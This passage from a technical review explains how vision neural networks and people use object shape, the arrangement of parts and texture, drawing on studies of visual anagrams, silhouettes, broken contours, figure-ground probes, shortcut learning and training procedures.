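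The change made people less accurate but had little effect on the convolutional networks. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), a news report on the study, changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help. No network could accurately predict people's answers to individual images, either.

The networks' steady accuracy shows that their answers did not depend on how the halves fitted together, but the networks may still have had information about it. The right answer for a Frankenstein bear is still "bear", so a network might detect the mismatch and give that answer anyway because no other category fits better. Doshi and colleagues also objected that flipping half of a symmetrical animal changes nothing, and that a plain black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

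### Two animals from sixteen patches

Doshi and colleagues avoided these problems with visual anagrams, pairs of images that contain the same 16 square patches in different places. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant, so a network that ignores the arrangement cannot classify both correctly.

The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a text description. At every step, the procedure was as follows:

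1. The model estimates the noise in the current image, given a description of the first animal.
2. The program moves the 16 patches to their second arrangement, and the model estimates the noise again, given a description of the second animal.
3. The program moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places and adds them to the first estimate.
4. The model uses the combined estimate to remove some of the noise.

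If ε₁ and ε₂ are the two estimates and Π is the rearrangement, the combined estimate is

ε = ε₁ + Π⁻¹(ε₂)

Each step therefore adjusts the same pixels to look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other. Every description specified a painting "with simple black paint texture on a grey background", so that the surface would not reveal the animal. The model first made an image 64 pixels wide and then a more detailed version 256 pixels wide, with patches 64 pixels across.

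The images show nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Most of the networks choose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, several of which may belong to one animal. For each animal, the researchers took the network's highest score among the relevant categories, such as the four kinds of bear, and counted the animal with the highest score as the answer. The Configural Shape Score is then

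CSS = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

A network that guessed at random, separately for each image, would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%. A network that used only an unordered list of the 16 patches would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both images. It could still name up to half of the individual images correctly.

In practice, the two images in a pair do not match perfectly. Rearranging the patches puts different ones side by side, which creates different edges along the seams. The researchers also cropped the images from 256 to 224 pixels before testing. This removes a quarter of each patch along the sides and 44% of each corner patch, so a patch that moves from the centre to a corner loses some of its content. A network might exploit these differences without using the overall arrangement.

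The BagNets can be used to check whether the seams reveal the answer, because their small receptive fields prevent them from comparing distant regions. About three quarters of the 33-pixel windows in an anagram cross at least one seam, yet the BagNet with this window size recognised both animals in only four of 72 pairs. Doshi and colleagues concluded that the seams do not reveal the answer. A more cautious conclusion is that the seams gave little help to BagNets trained on photographs, since a local model trained specifically on anagrams might make more use of them.

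### How the networks scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy on ImageNet counted by the network's first guess.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pairs correct, out of 72 | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | 75.0 | 56 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1 | 44 | 61.1 |
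| Standard ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 76.4 | 17 | 23.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 61.3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 55.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 41.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

SigLIP and the standard ViT-B/16 are vision transformers of the same size that divide an image into 16-pixel patches, and their accuracy on ImageNet differs by less than two percentage points. But SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions much as CLIP did, solved more than three times as many anagrams. A network can therefore classify photographs well yet fail to distinguish most of these arrangements, even if its architecture lets distant patches exchange information. An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs.

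The highest scores came close to the human score. People saw each of the 144 images for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of random grey noise to interrupt any lingering impression, and then chose one of nine icons. With only 72 pairs, a single pair changes a score by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between networks mean little. The researchers later made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 networks, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

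The Configural Shape Score is related to shape bias but measures something different. Across the networks, the correlation between the two was 0.64, so one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues had already adjusted shape bias to give some credit for accuracy:

adjusted shape bias = √(shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all trials)

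Even the adjusted score can rise without better shape recognition. For the network whose texture answers fell from 60% to 5% while its shape answers stayed at 20%, it rises from 0.22 to 0.40. This may be why stylised training raised shape bias while adding little or nothing to the Configural Shape Score. Switching off all but the strongest responses in each layer had the same effect. The pixels that most influenced a stylised ResNet-50 often formed small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object.

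The anagram score also predicted performance on other tests better than adjusted shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. On a test of whether networks classify by the object or its background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. These correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other abilities. Many of the 86 networks are closely related, and a better training method could improve all of these results at once.

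### Do the best networks simply know paintings better?

The anagrams are paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. SigLIP and other networks trained on large web collections probably had far more paintings in their training data, so their high scores could come partly from exposure to the style.

Doshi and colleagues replied that even low-scoring networks can recognise single anagram images, but they gave no figures with this reply. Success on single images is weak evidence unless it is fairly high. If a network names a proportion p of the images correctly, its Configural Shape Score can range from 2p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to p. If its errors on the two images of a pair are unrelated, the expected score is p². A network that names half of the images correctly might score 25% because paintings confuse it, or zero because it relies only on the patches. Researchers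 would have to compare each network's score with its own p² to distinguish these explanations. A score well below p² would suggest that the network tends to give both arrangements the same answer.

Better evidence comes from networks that learned from labels but represent position differently. The standard ViT-B/16 uses learned position embeddings, whereas other versions use the distance and direction between two patches when comparing them. The best known of these methods, rotary position embedding, rotates the numbers that describe each patch by an angle that depends on the patch's position. When the network compares two patches, only the difference between their angles affects the result, so the comparison depends on their relative position.

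A ViT-B/16 with a simpler form of relative position scored 38.9%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version. Four versions with rotary embeddings scored between 48.6% and 52.8%, a range of only three pairs. Greater familiarity with paintings probably doesn't explain these differences, since all of these networks learned from labels rather than captions. But the comparison isolates the effect of position only if the networks were otherwise trained the same way. Better training helped ResNet-50 considerably in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling tests, so a difference in training could account for part of the gain.

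Familiarity with paintings probably raises some scores, but the experiments do not show by how much. It cannot be the whole explanation, because one high-scoring network lost its ability when the researchers cut the links between distant patches.

### What happens inside the networks

In the masking experiment, Doshi and colleagues used DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 256 small patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each of the 16 large pieces of an anagram is therefore between four and five patches wide. The researchers restricted which patches could exchange information in one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away, and in the other, only from patches farther away. The class token, an extra element that gathers information for the final answer, kept its links to every patch.

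Keeping only the nearby links in a middle layer sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token considerably, while keeping only the distant links made little or no difference. The same masks affected the standard ViT-B/16 less, as expected for a network that relies less on distant patches.

However, the two masks remove very different numbers of connections. At most 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself, lie within two steps of any patch. The mask that keeps only these nearby links removes about 95% of the connections between patches, while the mask that cuts them removes about 5%. The first mask might do more damage just because it removes more. But it did much less damage in the early and late layers of DINOv2 than in the middle ones, so the number of missing links can't be the whole reason. A patch three steps away can also lie within the same large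 piece of the anagram, so the experiment shows that DINOv2 needs links longer than two steps but doesn't measure how much it needs links between different pieces.

A network that loses distant links in one layer might also compensate by using those in another. Doshi and colleagues therefore cut the distant links in every layer before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2. In all four, cutting the links in the middle layers caused the largest loss and the hardest one for other layers to offset.

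To include networks without attention, the researchers compared the internal responses to three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- the same pieces showing different animals, as in an anagram
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal

A layer that represents mainly local content should respond most similarly to images made from the same pieces, while a layer that represents the animal should respond most similarly to images of the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, the similarity between responses depended mainly on shared pieces. Shared category began to matter just after the midpoint, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the stronger effect through the last layer, and shared category had only a slight effect. EVA-CLIP scored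 77.8% on the anagrams, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

Across all the networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.80 with the influence of category in the last layer and −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces. The first correlation is less informative than it may seem, because any network that correctly names both animals must represent their categories somehow. The changes from layer to layer are more informative. They show that the best networks, like ResNet-50, begin with local content but differ in what they do with it later.

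A follow-up study, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated what a patch contains from where it is. In high-scoring networks, position information remained intact into the deeper layers, while the representation of each patch's content changed in response to distant patches. An analogy between letter parts also needs both context and position.

But naming an animal is easier than identifying its parts. Doshi and colleagues designed their score to test the arrangement of whole objects and did not test whether the networks could pick out a leg or an ear. A network could distinguish the elephant from the wolf and still be wrong about which patches form the trunk.

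### Silhouettes without details

Even recent networks that do well on anagrams do not necessarily match people whenever local detail is missing. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, describes how the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes with no internal detail. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, without a recognisable outline. A third kind filled the image with many small objects side by side, which kept their internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

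None of the networks fully matched the human pattern of recognition across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. According to Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen*, they sometimes mistook altered images for crossword puzzles. Crossword puzzles are one of the ImageNet categories, so black and white patterns may have been closer to those training examples than to photographs of animals or cars.

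The newspaper report attributes the networks' weakness to their dependence on local details and textures. This is plausible for many of them, but a silhouette test alone cannot establish it. A network may fail because it cannot use the overall shape, or because it was trained on few images of solid black objects. It may also succeed by recognising local shapes such as a beak or a handle, as VGG-19 seems to have done with Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes. Silhouettes therefore test how well a network classifies objects without texture and internal detail, which only partly reflects its sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

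### Recognising objects from broken contours

A drawing made of short, separated lines contains even less local information. To recognise the object, a person usually has to join the fragments into longer contours, a process called contour integration. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on images from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels. They broke the black and white outlines into either short line segments, which show the direction of the contour, or round dots, which do not.

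People and networks both named the original colour images perfectly. Some networks had trouble even with complete outlines, and all of them did far worse than people on broken ones. Most networks scored slightly above chance (about 8% with 12 categories), however severe the breaks were. People's accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 80%. People and some of the networks did better with line segments than with dots, so these networks used the direction of the fragments to some extent.

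The procedure may have favoured people a little. They saw a very broken version of an image first, then more complete ones until they could identify the object, so they could build on earlier guesses. This advantage is unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially as some networks could not reliably recognise complete outlines.

An earlier account of this research, Lonnqvist's *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, gives a slightly more positive picture of the largest networks. It reports that networks begin to approach human performance only when they train on about five billion images. The preference for line segments over dots also grew with the amount of training data, and networks with this preference did better on the task. Networks can evidently acquire sensitivity to contours, though most of the 1,038 had very little of it.

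Experiments with smaller networks support this. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects could not integrate contours as humans do, but could learn to with further training. An ordinary network's failure on broken contours is therefore poor evidence that its architecture makes the task impossible.

### Separating an object from its background

Some tasks that require a wide view are much easier for networks. One is figure-ground organisation, or deciding which regions of an image belong to an object and which to its surroundings. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes tests of whether 25 vision transformers contain this information and whether it depends on texture.

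The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a linear probe on the features of each layer. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

probability of figure = σ(wᵀf + b)

Here f is the list of features for one patch, w and b are values the probe learns, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on photographs with one prominent object. They left out patches that contained both object and background, and tested the best layer of each network on new photographs. The best probes labeled about 98% of patches correctly.

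The researchers then tested the same probes on images with the same outlines but different surfaces. They filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, sometimes swapped them, and sometimes split the object into two differently textured halves. For several networks, the probes did as well on these images as on ordinary photographs. Networks trained with object labels usually lost more accuracy, although DeiT III was an exception.

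This is strong evidence against an explanation based on texture alone. A patch deep inside a randomly textured object contains nothing that marks it as part of the object, because the same texture could have appeared in the background. The patch's features must therefore contain information from elsewhere in the image. Simply favouring the centre of the image, where photographers usually place the object, did much worse than the probes. Probes on untrained networks also did badly, so the architecture alone does not provide the ability.

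The researchers next used artificial shapes to find out which cues the networks had learned. The probes for all 25 networks tended to label a region as the object if the other region surrounded it, and many were nearly perfect at this. They did so even when the shape was unfamiliar and lay away from the centre. Most also favoured regions that bulge outwards, though less consistently. The evidence that they favoured regions with parallel edges was weaker, because simple rules about size and position did about as well. The probes did not clearly favour symmetrical regions.

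New probes trained directly on the symmetrical shapes did much better, so the networks contained information about symmetry that the original probes did not use as a cue for objects. In all these results, a successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the network uses it. Information about figure and ground was usually clearest in the middle layers, and in some networks this information became less accessible in later layers.

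Separating figure from ground is also easier than dividing a figure into parts. In Blank's letters, the black squares already separate the figure from its background. The brim and the body both belong to the figure, so a network could do the figure-ground task perfectly and still be unable to tell the brim from the body.

### Why these results do not contradict one another

The studies differ most clearly in how much useful content their images retain. An anagram has large pieces full of lines and brushwork, which the network has to combine correctly. A silhouette lacks internal lines and shading, which Cutler and colleagues point out also convey shape. In a broken drawing, a single fragment may reveal almost nothing, so the network has to group the fragments before it has any parts to arrange. SigLIP could therefore combine detailed pieces of a painting almost as well as people, while many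 similar networks failed on short line fragments.

The results also depend on which networks were tested. Baker and Elder tested convolutional networks, while the best results on anagrams came from transformers that learned from captions or without labels. The figure-ground study included only transformers. Large surveys cover many kinds of network, and when none matches people in every condition, several may still have come close in one. Training also affects what a single test can show. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that networks trained on sequences of views matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

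The anagram and figure-ground tests also measure different things. To solve an anagram, a network has to turn the arrangement of parts into the correct name. A figure-ground probe needs only information in one of the network's layers, which later layers may weaken or not use. The probe could therefore separate a silhouette from its background perfectly even if the network names the object incorrectly.

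Several of the negative results come from comparing networks with people, a much higher standard than beating chance. The standard ViT-B/16 solved 17 anagrams, while random guessing would solve about one, so it was somewhat sensitive to arrangement, though far less than SigLIP. Classifying each network as either sensitive or insensitive hides this difference.

### Texture-like coding in the human visual cortex

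People can recognise how parts are arranged, but some stages of human vision may not represent the arrangement clearly. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared pictures of objects with synthetic images that contained similar features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object, but models based on activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories could not, and neither could convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the researchers weighted the brain responses differently for each image, they recovered more information about the arrangement, so those regions contain at least some of it.

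More recently, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argued that networks predict the responses of the visual cortex well because both have texture-like representations. Many researchers have taken these accurate predictions as evidence that networks and the brain recognise objects in the same way. If the paper is right, a network can resemble the visual cortex closely and still fail to distinguish arrangements that people recognise at once.

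## Why does training favour local cues, and what changes that?

Training favours a local cue when the cue predicts the labels well and is easier for the network to learn than the arrangement of parts. Experiments that change one aspect of training at a time support this, and networks learn arrangements when nothing easier solves the task. It is less clear why the best recent networks are so sensitive to arrangement, because they differ from weaker ones in many ways at once.

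### Shortcuts, overfitting and inability

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitted and intended rules by the tests that each kind passes.

| Rule | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | Examples under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | Right | Wrong | Usually wrong |
| Shortcut | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Intended | Right | Right | Right |

The last column depends on what the designer wanted the network to learn, as in the stars and moons example. More examples of the same kind can fix overfitting but not a shortcut, because the misleading cue also predicts the label in the new examples.

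A network may also fail because it can't learn the intended rule at all. To test this, a researcher can remove the easier cue and retrain it. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, did this with simple artificial figures. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones green or magenta, so either shape or colour was enough to classify them. Other sets used L and T shapes, or stripes instead of colours.

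Four standard networks, two convolutional and two transformers, learned colour or texture and almost completely ignored shape. They scored about 50%, the chance level, on grey figures, and nearly 0% when the colours or stripes pointed to the wrong shape. But small convolutional networks trained on grey figures from the start reached nearly 100%, so their earlier failure came from relying on a shortcut. Some other architectures failed even when trained only on grey figures, which suggests that they were unable to learn the shapes.

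These figures test whether a network relies on shape or on colour and texture, but not whether it relies on global structure or local patterns. An L has a corner where a T has a junction, so a small window is enough to tell them apart. A horizontal rectangle has more horizontal edge than a vertical one, so a network could classify the rectangles by measuring the amount of horizontal edge.

### Predictivity and availability

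*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two quantities to explain which cues a network relies on. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily the network can extract and use it. A feature can be highly available because it is large, is repeated across the input, or takes little computation to recover.

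A linear model with two inputs shows how size alone can decide the matter. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs be x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both predict the label perfectly, but the first has three times the amplitude. The model's output is

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. Training with squared error changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(y − f)xᵢ

where η is the step size. At the first step f is zero, so w₁ becomes 3η and w₂ becomes η. The first feature now contributes w₁x₁ = 9ηy to the output and the second contributes ηy, a ratio of 9 to 1. Amplitude counts twice, because a larger input both receives a larger weight and is then multiplied by it.

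The ratio stays the same in later steps. Training ends when the two contributions add up to y, with 0.9y from the first feature and 0.1y from the second, because no error remains to strengthen the second. If the first feature is then reversed, as in a cue-conflict image, the output becomes −0.8y and the model gives the wrong answer, although the second feature is still correct. Geirhos and colleagues point to a similar effect in animals, which sometimes fail to learn that a new cue predicts food if they have already learned another cue that does.

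The larger feature's 9 to 1 advantage is only temporary if both features are noisy but equally reliable. When each is sometimes wrong independently of the other, a linear model can use the smaller one to correct some of the larger one's errors. If it trains for long enough on plenty of such data, it gives the two features equal influence, whatever their amplitudes.

Nonlinear networks correct the imbalance less well than linear models. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two noisy features and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier. Linear models relied on the two features in roughly the right proportion. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units made the network rely too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more. If the less predictive feature had enough extra amplitude, a network could rely on it more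 than on the more predictive one.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for any negative input. If a is a feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of each category's average from the boundary between the categories, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

For the noise they used, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, training favours the less reliable feature once its amplitude is only about 1.24 times that of the other. The formula rests on several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

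The same analysis includes a theorem that linear networks have no availability bias. This is consistent with the 9 to 1 example because the theorem's measure of bias depends on how a network's pattern of predictions changes when a feature's amplitude changes slightly, not on the predictions' overall size. In a linear network, such a change multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the measure shows no bias even if the network weights two features 9 to 1. The experiments are better evidence that nonlinearity matters.

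In images, a feature's amplitude can correspond to the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. In a second experiment, networks identified birds against backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on birds with a misleading background. For the same reason, networks should rely more on a texture that covers a whole object than on an outline a few pixels wide.

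Availability can explain why networks use a feature only if there is evidence for it besides that use. Hermann and colleagues provide this by setting the feature's amplitude or area themselves. In ordinary datasets, availability is harder to separate from how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability from training data, but the measure rises as the shortcut becomes more predictive. In bird photographs with two shortcuts, it also failed to detect the one that the network learned later.

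Jarvers and Neumann studied why colour and texture are so easy for networks to learn. They measured how much changing a network's weights for one training image also alters its output for other images. In networks sensitive to colour or texture, but not in those sensitive to shape, the images that affected one another strongly tended to belong to the same category, so their weight changes reinforced each other. When they reduced the influence of the colour and texture updates, networks learned to classify by shape. This result is much stronger evidence for their explanation than the measurements alone.

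A change in architecture also helped. In one small convolutional network, neighbouring positions competed, which suppressed responses in uniform areas and left those at the edges. After training on the coloured rectangles, the network classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly and followed shape in 68.6% of the images where shape and colour conflicted. It did less well with the L and T shapes.

### Simplicity bias

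A network may also choose a simple feature over a complex one of equal size. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Two categories on either side of a point on a line can be separated with one cut, while categories that alternate in five bands, or slabs, need four.

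Shah and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network with one hidden layer learns to use the single-cut feature and almost ignores a three-slab feature that predicts the label equally well. In experiments, fully connected networks given one simple feature and 249 complex ones also relied on the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features did not change their accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

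The researchers found the same pattern with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so it was capable of using them.

Networks sometimes relied on a simple feature even when more complex ones were more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while every seven-slab feature was always right. Although networks trained without the simple feature learned the slabs perfectly, those trained with it relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95% accuracy on new examples. Most of these networks fitted more than 99% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the cases that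 the simple feature got wrong. This overfitting removed the errors that might have pushed them towards the slab features.

Two common remedies, adversarial training and combining several networks, did not make the networks use the complex features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a more general definition of a feature and established the bias towards simple features for networks with one hidden layer.

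A simple feature can depend on the whole image. For example, a linear model can compute the total number of black pixels in a letter. Simplicity bias therefore explains a model's reliance on local patterns only if those patterns are the simplest way to predict the labels. That is plausible for textures in photographs, but Shah and colleagues assumed it without testing it.

### Surface statistics and filtered images

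Before most of this theory, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether networks depend on statistics that people barely notice. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Broad waves carry large areas of light and dark, and narrow ones carry fine detail. They made one version of each image without the narrowest waves and another without a random tenth of all waves, the same tenth for every image. They judged that the objects remained easy to recognise but did not test this with participants.

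The table shows the percentage of errors by a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Training images | Unaltered test images | Fine detail removed | Random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Fine detail removed | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random waves removed | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three kinds | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Removing fine detail more than quadrupled the errors of the network trained on unaltered photographs. The largest gap, 28 percentage points, came from training on images without the random waves. A 92-layer network gave similar results, so adding layers did little to help. In both networks, training on all three kinds of image reduced the gap to about two points.

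Jo and Bengio concluded that the networks had learned surface regularities instead of abstract concepts, and they doubted that mixed training had changed this. The results show that accuracy depended on the statistics of the training images, but not what the networks had learned about the objects. They also provide little evidence about whether the networks relied on local cues. Each Fourier wave extends across the whole image, so a network can be sensitive to surface statistics without relying only on small patches.

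### How random cropping favours texture

A common training procedure favours texture over shape. To add variety, researchers often cut a random piece from each photograph and enlarge it to the standard size. The piece may cover as little as 8% of the image, so it can show only an ear or a stretch of fur. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that this makes shape a less reliable cue than texture.

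One test of whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn used large letters made of many copies of a smaller letter. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training time for the large letter. Large shapes are therefore not always harder for these networks to learn than small ones.

The researchers then trained four kinds of network on ImageNet, once with random crops and once with centre crops, and tested them on cue-conflict images.

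| Network | Shape bias, random crops (%) | Shape bias, centre crops (%) | All answers that named the shape, random crops (%) | All answers that named the shape, centre crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 15.1 | 19.8 |

Each pair of networks differed only in the cropping, so the cropping caused the difference in texture bias. Raising the minimum size of the random crops also reduced this bias. The proposed reason is that random crops remove the overall shape. This is likely but less certain, because random crops also stretch objects and change their size. Even with centre crops, all four networks followed texture more often than shape.

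Combining other changes to the training images had a larger effect. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith distorted the colours, blurred some images, added noise and required each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph. With stronger distortions and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. The share of all its answers that named the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the increase did not come only from fewer texture answers. Its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on drawings of ImageNet objects but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary photographs.

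Among 16 architectures trained in a similar way, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also had a higher shape bias. But changing ResNet-50's training images raised its shape bias and lowered its accuracy, so the correlation across models doesn't mean that increasing a model's shape bias will improve its accuracy.

In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. Training with labels on images altered in the same way raised the bias to 40.4%, so the alterations accounted for the whole advantage. The self-supervised and caption-trained transformers that do well on visual anagrams also differ from ordinary classifiers in their data and training procedures, so their scores alone do not show that the training objective is responsible.

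Training also affects how a network uses the information it has. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of networks that favoured texture. The classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6% when they used responses from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The later layers removed some of the shape information. So a network that answers with the texture may still represent the shape, although a classifier can often recognise a shape from a distinctive piece of its outline.

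### People and networks with the same local cue

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and networks the same new categories to learn. Each figure was made of coloured patches grouped into segments, whose arrangement gave it an overall shape. Both this shape and a second cue identified the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average patch size or the colour of the whole figure. There were five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

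When shape and a second cue were both perfectly reliable, a ResNet-50 relied mainly on the second cue, while people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. People scored only 20% to 24% when the shape was missing and the second cue remained. In the fourth experiment, 12 of the 25 people relied on shape and 13 on the colour of the whole figure.

Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable by leaving it out of 20% of the training images. The network relied almost entirely on the second cue. People still used shape in the first three experiments, although it was no longer the best predictor. Earlier training on stylised photographs, which raises shape bias, did not stop the network from switching. It switched even when the researchers retrained only its last layer.

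The network was following the more reliable rule, so this is not quite a case of shortcut learning. An ideal statistical learner would have used both cues. The experiment does show that a network that learned to prefer shape on one set of images may lose that preference when trained on another.

A preference for shape does not fully explain why people ignored the local cues. In another experiment with no coherent shape, people still could not learn the categories from a single patch (17.5% accuracy) or the colour of one segment (21.5%). They reached 52.4% with patch size and 98.7% with overall colour. The network learned all four cues. Telling people which cue to look for and giving them more time did not help, though each of these groups had only ten people. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limits on memory make such cues hard for people to use.

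### Tasks that only the arrangement can solve

The most direct way to make a network learn an arrangement is to remove every other useful cue. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) built patterns from four handwritten letters on a five-by-five grid. In the local task, every category had the same arrangement but a different set of letters. In the configural task, every category used the letters L, R, N and M, and only their arrangement differed.

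The networks saw one example from each of four new categories and had to match another pattern to the right category, even if the researchers had rotated or shrunk it. Networks trained on only four categories did poorly on the configural task. With more categories, they quickly approached their best performance, although the total number of training images stayed the same. They did just as well on this task with letters they had never seen in a pattern, but their accuracy on the local task dropped.

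Jang and colleagues then trained networks on patterns in which both the letters and their arrangement identified the category. These networks did much better when only the arrangement was informative than when only the letters were, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Units in the early layers responded mainly to particular letters, and more of the units in later layers responded to particular arrangements.

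Predictivity and availability may explain the reversal. Each letter came in hundreds of handwritten versions, while the places on the grid were fixed. The categories also differed in which squares were occupied, so a network could recognise the pattern of four dark spots without telling an L from an R. The success with unfamiliar letters fits this explanation. The experiment therefore shows that networks can learn where things are relative to one another, but it does not show that they can work out which part fills which role, which Blank's letters also require.

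The researchers also suggested that arrangements are more useful when objects rotate and change size. All their main training included such changes, so they had no comparison to isolate the effect. They found a similar preference for arrangement in networks trained on photographs of faces, but not in networks trained on ImageNet. The two groups differed in both images and task.

Another way to remove texture is to train networks to recognise faces that differ only in their three-dimensional geometry. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, and their networks readily recognised textured faces as well. Networks trained on face photographs had almost no success with the faces that differed only in geometry. Lee, Ying and colleagues also trained networks to identify both the person and the emotion in ordinary textured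 faces. Expressions change the geometry of a face, so the emotion task made geometry useful without removing texture. Adding this task reduced texture bias, and training on just four people was enough for the networks to generalise to others.

In Blank's problem, removing the local cues is harder. Even with both blocky *a*'s in the training set, a rule based on position and a small window mislabels so few pixels that training has little error to correct. A designer could give those pixels more weight or add many more such pairs of letters.

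### Learning from many views

An object's colour usually stays much the same as an observer moves, while its image changes with every step. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether a network can learn about shape from these changes. They trained vision transformers to give similar responses to video frames that occurred close together in time. Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour. After training on videos from cameras worn on people's heads, all but the smallest network grouped new objects by shape.

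The researchers then recreated an experiment in which newly hatched chicks had lived in a chamber with a single object. A simulated animal moved around a virtual chamber and recorded 80,000 images of one rotating object. Again, all but the smallest network learned to group new objects by shape. Putting the images in random order prevented this. When the animal kept its head still, or jumped between locations instead of moving smoothly, most networks became only partly sensitive to shape.

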